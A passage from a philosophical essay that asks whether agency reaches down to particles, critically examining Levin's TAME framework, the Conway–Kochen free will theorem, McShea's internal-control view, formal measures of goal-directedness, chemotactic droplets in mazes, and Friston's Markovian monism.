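Ball's comparison suggests that we can simply keep the criterion and drop the additional demand. That demand would also imply that photosynthesis has no effects, since the molecules already account for everything that happens in a leaf. If having a goal consists partly in having a mechanism that detects and corrects errors, the goal makes a difference whenever the mechanism does. For example, a thermostat with a cut wire no longer keeps the room at 20 degrees when the weather changes, and a bacterium with damaged sugar receptors can still swim but no longer finds its way to the centre of the dish.

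The criterion still counts against claims that the simplest systems have goals. Someone who says that a pebble or a glass bead has a goal should be able to describe a second one, with the same forces acting on it, that lacks the goal and behaves differently. We can make such a counterpart for a thermostat just by cutting a wire.

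## Does agency reach down to particles by degrees?

The biologist Michael Levin regards feedback devices such as thermostats as the simplest clear cases of goal-directedness, but he suggests that particles have a little of it too. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (Levin, 2022) presents a framework for comparing all possible minds, whether they evolved, were made in a laboratory or both.

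### A scale of persuadability

Levin ranks systems by the best way to change their behaviour, and calls this their persuadability. To change a simple machine's behaviour, we have to rebuild its parts. With a thermostat, we can turn the dial and leave the rest to the device. We can train an animal without knowing anything about its brain. For example, a trainer can use rewards alone to teach a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, although nobody knows how to produce this ability by controlling the bird's neurons one by one.

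On this view, we have to find out how much agency a system has by experiment, testing which model of the system lets us predict and control it most efficiently. Philosophers can't settle the question by defining "agency". Levin applies this to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Computer models of these networks show simple forms of learning, so doctors might be able to change what the real ones do by training them with timed doses of drugs. Biologists usually assume that they have to rewire the network instead. The training hypothesis is useful because experiments could show it to be wrong.

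Levin gives two reasons for thinking that no sharp line separates real cognition from "just physics". The first is that evolution works in small steps, so no creature with a mind had parents that entirely lacked one. The second is that engineers can connect a human brain to a few electronic aids, or put a few cultured human brain cells in a robot, and could in principle build anything in between. He thinks that no percentage of living cells in these hybrids could mark the point where real cognition starts.

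Levin calls homeostatic circuits, which keep some quantity near a set value as a thermostat does, an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, meaning its most basic case. He adds that a kind of goal-directedness "permeates all of physics".

### The thermos and the particle

Near the end of the paper, Levin asks what the smallest possible agent would need. He suggests that "unpredictability and ability to pursue goals seem key", and that even single particles have both to a degree, through quantum indeterminacy and least-action behaviour. He leaves open whether agency ever reaches zero or only keeps getting smaller.

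But in the same paper, Levin denies that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no model of a thermos's thoughts explains its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better thermos. The same reasoning seems to apply to electrons. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict what electrons do, and nobody has improved on those predictions by supposing that electrons want something.

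The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since knowing something may take more than the smallest degree of agency. The unpredictable behaviour of a thermos's particles also averages out, so the flask might rank below the particles it consists of. Levin leaves for future work the question of how these capacities add up, or fail to, in ordinary lumps of matter. Still, he judges the thermos by an experimental test that the particle would fail, and he judges the particle by a list of properties instead.

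The particle also fits badly with other parts of the framework. Levin says that every agent consists of parts, but as far as physicists know, an electron has none. He also proposes that all selves use energy to reach particular states despite interference. A free electron has no store of energy to use for correcting its course.

Levin's biology doesn't depend on the claim about particles. In his account, cells join into larger agents by exchanging electrical signals, and those cells already contain feedback circuits. He says biologists can test these ideas without accepting that minds are everywhere.

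### From no sharp line to no lower limit

The argument from continuity goes roughly as follows. People have agency, and a series of small steps leads from people down to the simplest things. None of these steps takes us from something with agency to something with none, so the simplest things have some agency too.

The same reasoning would show that nobody is bald. Removing one hair from a man who has 100,000 doesn't make him bald, and neither does removing the next, yet he is bald when they are all gone. Similarly, no animal that clearly wasn't a mammal gave birth to one that clearly was, but the single-celled ancestors of mammals were not slightly mammalian.

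Agency could rise smoothly from zero even if, as a gradualist might reply, it is a quantity like weight rather than a label like "bald". When a car pulls away gently, its speed doesn't jump, but the car was not moving at all before it set off. Levin also accepts that new abilities can appear quite suddenly along the continuum, as steam does when water boils.

Even a sound argument from evolution would not extend to electrons. Evolution connects organisms with their ancestors through reproduction and inheritance. An electron is a part of a bacterium, not one of its ancestors, and parts often lack the properties of the whole. For example, a single water molecule is not slightly liquid. The argument from hybrids doesn't extend to electrons either, since removing the last living cell from a hybrid leaves a robot.

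Life is a harder comparison, because some gradualists accept the conclusion for life too. Fields and Levin (2025), in *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, argue that no sharp line separates living systems from other things that persist, and they seriously ask whether life had a single origin, at the Big Bang. Others extend the continuum only as far as life. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) builds on Levin's work but aims at a theory of cognition for all living systems. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* describes an enactivist version of continuity, in which life and mind share basic principles.

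The gradualist's best reply is that anyone who draws a line between systems with agency and systems without it should give a reason for drawing it there. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin says that development and evolution make a continuum "the null hypothesis", the one to accept until somebody shows otherwise. It is fair to ask for such a reason from people who grant real preferences to fish but not to bacteria, and can't say what bacteria lack.

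Levin says that pursuing a goal requires a way to measure the present state, a stored set point, and a way to reduce the difference between them. All three can be crude, so there may be many borderline cases among molecules and cells. But an electron has none of them, so by Levin's own account it doesn't pursue goals. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay in the magazine Noema, he claims that cognition goes down to the molecular level, and his evidence is that small chemical networks can learn. A network can store a trace of its past in the amounts of its different chemicals. This doesn't show that each molecule in the network can learn, let alone each electron.

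### Are particles free?

Fields and Levin support the claim about unpredictability with a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) argue that if experimenters have a certain kind of freedom, so do particles. They call a response free if it is not a function of anything that happened earlier.

The theorem concerns a type of particle with a property called squared spin. A measurement of this property in any direction gives either 0 or 1. The proof rests on three assumptions:

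- **SPIN:** measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0.
- **TWIN:** physicists can prepare two particles that give the same answer whenever someone measures them in the same direction.
- **MIN:** if the two measurements are so far apart that light could not travel from one to the other in time, each experimenter can choose freely what to measure, and neither particle's answer depends on the choice made at the other end.

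Suppose that one experimenter measures a particle in three perpendicular directions, chosen from 40 such sets, while the other measures its twin in one of 33 directions. Suppose also that the past, together with the local experimenter's choice, determines the result of each measurement. MIN implies that the twin's result can't depend on which set of three is chosen far away, and TWIN implies that the two particles' results must match whenever the directions match. So the past must already have fixed a single result, 0 or 1, for each of the 33 directions.

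But no such list of results exists. Every direction perpendicular to a 0 must be a 1, and two perpendicular 1s require a 0 in the direction perpendicular to both. If we follow these rules through the 33 directions, we reach two perpendicular directions that must both be 0, which SPIN forbids. So at least one of the assumptions is false, or the past doesn't determine the particles' results.

Fields and Levin conclude that every physical system resists complete control by local causes and can therefore act in surprising ways. The strong version of the theorem still has the form "if we are free, then particles are", contrary to what they say, because the experimenters' free choice is part of the MIN axiom. Conway and Kochen allow a computer to make the choices, but say that somebody would still have to choose the program freely. *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) gives a proof that is supposed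 to avoid choice and free will, but it still concludes only that earlier events don't determine a particle's response.

We could also escape the contradiction by giving up locality, which means roughly that distant events can't influence each other faster than light. Landsman's *Randomness?* (2019) states the theorem as the claim that determinism, the predictions of quantum mechanics, locality and free choice can't all hold. Tumulka's *Comment on "The Free Will Theorem"* (2006) argues that we must give up locality anyway, because of an earlier theorem by the physicist John Bell. If so, the free will theorem gives us no reason to reject determinism as well.

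### Chance is not choice

Conway and Kochen argue that if particles' responses really are undetermined, they are not merely random either. They reason that it would make no difference if all the random numbers were drawn in advance. The responses would then depend on information from the past, which the theorem also rules out.

Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, found the mistake in this argument by building a simple model that runs on chance and satisfies all three assumptions. Say that the second experimenter's direction matches the first of the three directions measured on the other particle. The model then gives each of these results a probability of one third:

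| First particle's three answers | Twin's answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The twins always agree, and the second one gives a 0 a third of the time whatever the first experimenter measures. Drawing the random numbers in advance would require a separate list for each of the 1,320 possible pairs of choices. Each particle's response would then depend on both experimenters' choices, which MIN forbids. So the theorem doesn't rule out chance, but the chance has to belong to the pair, because two separate coins would not always agree.

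Fields and Levin anticipate the objection about randomness and reply that even randomness gives a system a degree of autonomy, which they regard as the minimum for a place on the scale of agency. But the particle has no influence over its own odds. *Quantum Will* (2013) states, "Quantum randomness follows no will." In these experiments a 0 comes up a third of the time in every direction. A particle that preferred 0 and could act on its preference would produce it more often.

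Agency also doesn't seem to need this sort of unpredictability. Levin's own elementary case, the homeostatic circuit, works better the more reliable it is. Randomness can help an agent, but only if something else makes use of it. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. It senses food and makes longer runs when the concentration is higher, so it tends to move towards the food.

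Scale is also a problem. In their original 2006 paper, *The Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen describe particles as "continually making their own decisions", but add that in large objects these decisions almost cancel out. They strongly believe that brains prevent some of this cancelling, and that our own free will comes from what is left, but they don't explain how brains do this. Without a mechanism that prevents the cancelling, even real freedom in particles would explain nothing about human agency.

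### Least action in a single particle

Levin's other reason for putting particles on the scale is that they obey the principle of least action. He adopts Nagel's two criteria for goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, but obeying the principle doesn't give an electron either of them, just as it didn't for the nudged ball.

A further difficulty with particles is that nothing clearly shows both of Levin's properties at once. A 1 kg ball follows a definite path of stationary action but has hardly any quantum unpredictability, while an electron passing through a narrow slit is obviously unpredictable but has no such path to follow.

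A hydrogen atom might be a better candidate for agency than a lone electron. After a collision has given it extra energy, it usually gives off light and soon returns to its lowest state, whichever higher state it was in, so its behavior is both plastic and persistent. But the atom is more like the ball coming to rest in the bowl than like a thermostat, because no part of it registers an error and controls a supply of energy.

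### Bach, Fields and Levin on the lowest level

Levin put the question about particles to Chris Fields and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast (*Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*). Bach thought that the lowest level was "just mechanical". He compared particles to the small whirlpools that form when we move a hand through bathwater. Most of the ripples die away and the whirlpools last a little longer, but the water wasn't trying to make them. For Bach, agency means controlling future states, which requires a model of the future, and cells have one. He doubted that anyone could build intelligence out of subatomic particles without using atoms or molecules.

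Bach could imagine a storm system on Jupiter becoming intelligent before the first cell did, because even the simplest cell is so complicated, so he wasn't defending a special status for life. To test whether a storm was intelligent, he would simulate it from physics alone and see whether the real storm departed from the simulation in a way that only memory and planning could explain.

Fields agreed that planning takes some complexity, but would not say where it starts. What we call a particle, he said, may be a complicated mess at its own scale, and we have no instruments that could show us. Our theories treat it as simple because they have to predict what we can observe at our scale. He thought the smallest thing whose intelligence we can study is probably a cell, or a bounded set of chemical pathways inside one.

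This is more cautious than his paper with Levin, which calls every persisting system an agent but electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive". The caution is reasonable, but it doesn't favour either side. If we can't observe what goes on inside a particle, we can't rule out something like agency there, but we have no evidence for it either.

Levin answered that the field needs agreed experimental tests, and that very simple droplets would be a good place to start. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that chemistry doesn't make mistakes but a developing embryo does, such as birth defects. This counts against his own claim about particles. An embryo can go wrong because there is something it was supposed to become, and nothing an electron does could count as a mistake in this sense.

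### Direction from outside, control from inside

The biologist Daniel McShea also thinks that agency comes in degrees, but his theory ranks particles differently. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that goal-directed behaviour happens when a larger field surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. They count any large structure that can do this as a field, including light, a chemical gradient or gravity. A dung beetle, for example, rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile by following patterns of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle needs its brain too, but the information about which way to go comes only from the sky.

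On this theory, a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a very small degree, because gravity directs it to the bottom. But it has practically no agency, because agency is control of the self by the self, and a rock controls no part of itself. A bacterium has some agency because it controls the flagellum that drives it, and a beetle has more because it has many more nested layers of control. Babcock and McShea don't discuss electrons, but an electron in an electric field would presumably rank with the rock.

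The theory also explains why determinism and agency are separate questions. In a deterministic world, someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it. Someone who could make them land on six would have control, even if earlier causes determined every thought behind the throw. If this is right, the Conway–Kochen theorem doesn't address whether particles have agency, because it concerns what determines a particle's response, not whether the particle controls it.

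Babcock and McShea accept that, on their theory, a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient around it, because then nothing outside directs its swimming. It does whatever its own machinery makes it do, and eventually starves. They think this surprising consequence is a virtue of the theory, since organisms do best when they give up some of their agency and let the environment guide them.

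However, this treats guidance too much like force. Babcock and McShea themselves compare a swimmer dragged out to sea by a current with one who swims out to get away from noisy children, and say that only the second acts as an agent. The bacterium in a gradient is more like the second swimmer. The current would carry out even a dead swimmer, but a bacterium has to be alive to climb the gradient. The food influences the bacterium's path only through the bacterium's own receptors, so following the food looks like a use of its agency, not a loss of it.

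Their idea of control is also broad. One thing controls another, in their sense, if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. They therefore grant some agency to hurricanes, because the rotating air directs the calm eye at the centre. By that standard a pebble might have some agency too, since its core warms up whenever its outer layer does. To exclude the pebble, they would need a narrower idea of control, in which the controlling part corrects errors, and the hurricane would have to meet that standard too.

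## How could degrees of agency be measured?

A measure of agency might settle disagreements like Levin and McShea's over how to rank very simple things. Most proposed measures build on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

### The intentional stance as a wager

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's makeup. From the design stance, we assume it works as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we expect it to do what a rational agent in its place would do.

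Taking the intentional stance is a bet that beliefs and goals will predict a thing's behaviour better than the other stances, or nearly as well for much less work. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The stance fails for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. It clearly succeeds for a program that plays Go. A full description of the program's neural network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict that it will make good moves. For a thermostat, neither kind of description has much advantage, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting".

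### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the wager into a calculation. An observer watches a system and considers two families of hypotheses. Device hypotheses link each situation directly to a move. Agent hypotheses name a goal and predict the moves that would best achieve it. If the observer starts with even odds, then after watching the system

P(agent) / P(device) = *M*ₐ / *M*_d,

where *M*ₐ is the probability that the agent family gave to the observed moves, averaged over its hypotheses, and *M*_d is the same for the device family.

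Suppose a system is in a long corridor with a red balloon at the right-hand end and three other balloons at the left. It can move up, down, left or right, and it reaches the red balloon by taking ten steps to the right. On the device view, we start with no idea what it does in an empty corridor, so the first step has a probability of 1/4. After seeing one step to the right, we give the next a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. The product of all ten is 0.0035. On the agent view, we have to guess which balloon it wants and how reliably it picks the best move. If it wants the red one, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. Multiplying by 1/4 for the choice of balloon gives 0.023, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent.

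A marble rolling down a slightly tilted corridor would get the same odds, because we gave no special weight to the hypothesis "it always moves right" within the device family. If we give that hypothesis a tenth of the family's weight, the odds become about 4.5 to 1 in favour of a device. The odds therefore depend on whether the observer knows about gravity.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons. The table gives the surprisal of the observed moves under each view, and a lower number means the moves were more probable under that view.

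| Behaviour | Device view (nats) | Agent view (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Going straight to a balloon gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The random mover gets a 92 per cent chance of being a device, although neither the agent view nor the device view describes it well. Assuming that all four moves are always equally likely gives a surprisal of 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either view.

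The result also depends on how much computation the observer can do. An observer with unlimited time could consider every possible program and favour the shorter ones. But a device program can contain a planner, which adds only a fixed amount to its length, so this observer's evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

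### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. They argue that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Under their definition the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

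Their main example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so setting off to the right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If we usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will set off to the left. If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should learn to set off away from the cheese.

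We can try the same test on a falling ball whose supposed goal is to get as low as possible. We slide a table under the ball, with a hole 10 centimetres to one side of its path. A small detour would now take the ball to the floor, but it still falls straight down and lands on the tabletop. A ball in a bowl does change course if we tilt the bowl, but this doesn't pass the test, because tilting changes the force on the ball and the test requires us to change only what the ball's movements lead to.

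The thermostat fails the test too. If we replace its heater with a cooler, it still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This fits *E. coli*, whose early response to warmth weakened over generations when warmth no longer signalled a lack of oxygen. However, a hammer together with its designers would also pass, since they would have made it differently if nails were different. We therefore learn little about the thermostat itself by including its design process in the test.

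### How well does a goal predict?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We compare the mouse with a family of model mice that choose each direction with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where β measures how strongly the cheese guides the choice. The best match has β = ln 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The mouse's score is how much better this model predicts its choices than a coin toss does:

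0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero. In simulations, MacDermott and colleagues found that a system's score for reaching a target fell when they made the target larger, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

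But suppose a ball starts in the middle of a track that tilts left or right at random. If we treat the ball's direction as a choice and the lower end of the track as its goal, the ball scores 0.69, well above the first mouse's score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose. If the choice of goals is flexible enough, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score for "aiming" at its own movements. They interpret the score as the evidence that certain variables provide, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from spurious ones. Such an experiment would help with the ball, which would still set off downhill if the track were bent so that the downhill direction led to a dead end partway down.

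### Reading beliefs into a machine

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat a machine's states as beliefs. Suppose that input *s* takes the machine from state *y* to state *y*′. We assign each state a belief about some hidden fact *h*, and we supply a model of how *h* produces inputs. The new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

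*p*(*h* | *y*) *p*(*s* | *h*) = *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*h* | *y*′).

One of their examples is a machine that stores only how many more inputs of one kind it has received than of another. A counter on a shop door does this if it adds 1 when somebody enters and subtracts 1 when somebody leaves. We can interpret the counter as inferring whether a coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, with each entry counting as heads and each exit as tails. If a count of 0 means even odds, a count of 3 means odds of 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. Another entry makes them 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. But we could equally suppose that the coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, in which case a count of 3 would mean odds of 27 to 1.

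Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the counter favours either. Virgo and colleagues accept this, even though there is no coin, because they want to allow for reasoners with consistent but false beliefs. The free energy principle, by contrast, derives a system's beliefs from the statistics of its real surroundings.

The condition excludes some systems. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which it has nothing to learn, but a finite machine has no other if it is so noisy that any input could take it from any state to any other. Consistency is therefore a useful minimum requirement for belief, but the door counter meets it. Virgo and colleagues call systems that meet it reasoners, and would reserve "agent" for those that we can also interpret as acting on their beliefs.

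### What depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every such verdict depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency and divide it into four conditions, each of which requires a choice:

- **Boundary:** a stick may or may not count as part of the person who is using it.
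- **Source of action:** whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables we put in our causal model.
- **Goal:** even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule that links inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

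*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It supports this by criticising both attempts to find goals in a system's internal states and MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

Abel and colleagues show that people have to make these choices, but Abel and colleagues go too far in calling them arbitrary. There are good reasons to draw a bacterium's boundary at its membrane rather than through its middle. They admit that they have no formal proof and no principle for choosing a frame, although they suggest choosing the one that best predicts or explains.

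A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Both are facts, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Nobody has such a rule for agency, so an observer who considers the thermostat alone and one who includes its designers can each be right about their own question but can't convert one answer into the other.

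The evidence so far supports comparisons between systems much more than it supports a single scale on which everything from electrons to people has a definite amount of agency. For example, the drone corrected for the gust of wind and the ball didn't, no matter who measured their positions.

### Droplets in mazes

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010), experimenters placed acid at one exit of a maze, and droplets took the shortest path to it. *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016) explains how. The acid spreads through the maze in about 40 seconds, and its concentration changes most steeply along the shortest path. This gradient creates differences in surface tension, which make the liquid flow and move the droplet. In Lee's algorithm, a computer labels every square of a maze with its distance from the exit,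 then follows the decreasing numbers to the exit. The spreading acid does this labelling, so most of the problem is solved before the droplet sets off.

*Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (Jin, Krüger and Maaß, 2016) describes a similar experiment with a control. The oil droplets move towards higher concentrations of a soap-like chemical. The shortest path through the maze was 6 millimetres long. With a source of the chemical at the exit, the droplets that got through travelled 9.2 millimetres on average. With the chemical spread evenly, they travelled 15.5 millimetres and explored the whole maze. The physical account predicts this difference. If the droplets wanted to get out, we would expect short paths in both cases.

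Physicists can sometimes even calculate a droplet's route. *Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet* describes a droplet that crossed a maze at about 20 centimetres per second when the experimenters applied a voltage. They calculated the electric potential throughout the maze and found that it fell most steeply along the shortest path, which the droplet took. The review *Droplets* describes movement along an imposed gradient as "closest in kind to a ball rolling down a hill".

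A newer experiment is more impressive because nothing at the exit guides the droplets. Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, used droplets about 4 millimetres wide that release a polymer and move away from it. In a dead end the polymer cannot escape, so it builds up and repels the droplet before it enters. Sixty droplets went through a maze with 17 junctions. They took the correct path on the first attempt about 80 per cent of the time and got out in 321 seconds on average.

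If we treat each junction as a choice between two directions, the droplets' score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is about 0.19 nats per junction, the same as the mouse's. But a simple equation also predicts their behaviour:

*m***r̈** + γ**ṙ** = β∇*c* + noise.

Here **r** is the droplet's position, *m* its mass, γ the drag and *c* the concentration of the polymer. β is negative, so the droplet moves away from high concentrations. A second equation describes how the polymer spreads. Droplets simulated with these equations also solved the maze.

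The equations also predict that the droplet will fail, taking paths almost at random, if it responds too weakly to the polymer. They imply that a dead end lined with something that absorbed the polymer should attract the droplet much as an exit does. Someone who thought the droplet wanted to leave the maze would have no reason to expect this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the mechanism as purely physical and say that the droplet needs no complex information processing.

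### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in a system with no hidden parts. They adapted bubble, insertion and selection sort, three standard methods for putting numbers in order. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but in their version each of 100 numbers, or "cells", follows its own rule. In bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Some cells were "frozen" and could not move themselves.

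Zhang and colleagues measured how sorted an array was by counting neighbours in the right order. This count sometimes fell before it rose further, a pattern they call delayed gratification. Their index compares each gain with the loss before it. For bubble sort, the index averaged over 100 runs rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They conclude that the array backtracks more when there are obstacles to get around.

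The algorithm is a simpler explanation for the dips. In the array 2, 4, 1, 3, two neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, with only one such pair, and two more swaps finish the job. But if we count every pair in the wrong order, neighbouring or not, the count falls from three to two, one and zero. Every bubble-sort swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure the array never backtracks. The index also measures how large the gains are relative to the losses, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking. Ordinary versions of bubble and insertion sort, run by a single program, showed the same trend.

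Less predictably, when Zhang and colleagues randomly gave each cell one of two different rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather together for a while, although neither rule included an instruction to do so. The table shows the highest average share of neighbours with the same rule. In the controls, the cells were still divided into two groups, but both groups had identical rules.

| Rules in the array | Peak clustering | Peak in control |
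|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for each other, but they also tested differences in speed as a cause and accept that these can explain the clustering. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps, while bubble and insertion sort each need about 2,450 to 2,480. Faster cells would reach their places first and so end up together for a time. The effect should then be weakest when bubble and insertion cells mix, and it is. When many cells had equal values, so that sorting no longer pulled the clusters apart, clustering also lasted to the end in the two mixes with selection sort. An affinity for similar cells would not explain why the effect depends on which rules are in the mix.

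The experiment still supports Levin's advice to test even familiar systems, because it led the researchers to look for a pattern they had not programmed.

### Search efficiency

In 2025 Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin proposed measuring intelligence by how much effort a system saves compared with a blind search:

*K* = log₁₀ (cost of a random search / cost of the system's own search).

A system with a *K* of 2 reaches its goal using a hundredth of the resources that a random search would need. The measure has been applied to amoebae that follow chemical signals and to flatworms that regrow their heads.

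If we measure each search by distance and use droplets without a gradient as the random search, Jin and colleagues' droplets have a *K* of log₁₀ (15.5/9.2), or about 0.2. This is a fair summary of how much the gradient helped, but *K* would be the same whether the droplets were searching or the chemical was simply pulling them along.

A glass bead shows how serious this problem is. A solid bead 4 micrometres wide sinks through 1 centimetre of water in about 13 minutes. If it were no denser than water, random collisions with water molecules would take about 16 years, on average, to bring it from the surface to the bottom. The sinking bead is therefore more than half a million times faster than a blind search, which gives it a *K* of nearly 6 when measured by time. Gravity and the drag of the water explain the whole difference.

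## What have philosophers of mind built on these principles?

Even a perfect measure of agency would leave open whether the thing measured has a mind. Agency is acting on one's surroundings in pursuit of one's own goals. Cognition is taking in, storing and using information, as a chess program does when it works out a move. Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Sentience has two meanings. Most philosophers call a creature sentient if it can feel things such as pain, but the word can also mean only that a thing responds to what reaches its senses, as a smoke alarm does.

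Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, found this ambiguity in the paper that introduced strange particles, whose internal states respond to their own actions only through their senses. Friston and his colleagues had called the behaviour of such particles sentient and quoted the physicists Werner Heisenberg and David Bohm on consciousness, but never explained how sentience and consciousness were related. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues accept that a system might count as sentient if information matters to it according to whether that information helps it persist, but they object to treating this as consciousness. Although a conscious brain refers to itself, self-reference is not enough for consciousness, because a computer program that reports its memory use also refers to itself. They also object that the paper used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably,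 since a system can run on its own internal dynamics without planning how to reach a goal.

Levin uses "cognition" for a wide range of adaptive responses, and most of his 2022 paper sets consciousness aside. Near the end, he argues that if mechanisms in the brain make us conscious, we have to take seriously the possibility that other organs and tissues with the same mechanisms are conscious to some degree. He concludes that consciousness of some kind must be very widespread among things that produce and maintain themselves.

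His own example of general anaesthesia shows why this doesn't follow. Under an anaesthetic, a person's cells stay healthy, but the person loses consciousness and regains it only when the cells can communicate normally again. So the consciousness we know about requires the right kind of cells to work together in a certain way, and we don't know whether liver cells ever do.

### One system, two descriptions

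Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) say at the start of *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* that by "sentience" they mean only responsiveness to sensory impressions. They address Descartes's mind–body problem. If mind and matter are different kinds of thing, it is hard to see how a decision could move an arm.

Friston and colleagues argue that anything with a Markov blanket has two descriptions. One example is the air in a room that shares a wall with another room. The first description gives the probability that the air is at each temperature, now and later. In the second, the air's present temperature encodes a belief about the temperature next door. They call these descriptions the intrinsic and extrinsic information geometries because each comes with a way to measure the distance between probability distributions.

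Suppose that air at 18 degrees encodes the belief that next door is at 16 degrees, give or take 1, and air at 19 degrees encodes 17, give or take 1. These beliefs are one unit apart. If the uncertainty were only a tenth of a degree, they would be ten units apart, because they would hardly overlap. The first description has distances too. If we know that the air starts at 25 degrees, the range of probable temperatures shifts as the room cools, and the distance it moves adds up until the room reaches its steady state.

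The two descriptions are linked, since a change in the air's temperature also changes the belief that the temperature encodes. We can derive the forces on the internal states from either a thermodynamic potential or the free energy of the encoded beliefs, and these two quantities differ only by a scale factor. So nothing mental has to exert a force on anything physical. The resulting view, Markovian monism, holds that there is fundamentally only one kind of thing, with one kind of irreducible property, and that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket.

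This removes the puzzle about interaction, but many things can be described in two ways without having a mind. A tree's rings are layers of wood and also a record of past rainfall. We don't have to explain how the record acts on the wood, but we don't conclude that the tree remembers the dry years. Friston and colleagues largely agree. They say that the second description gives a system computational properties, not consciousness, and they point out that we can credit a lectern with the belief that doing nothing is the best way to last.

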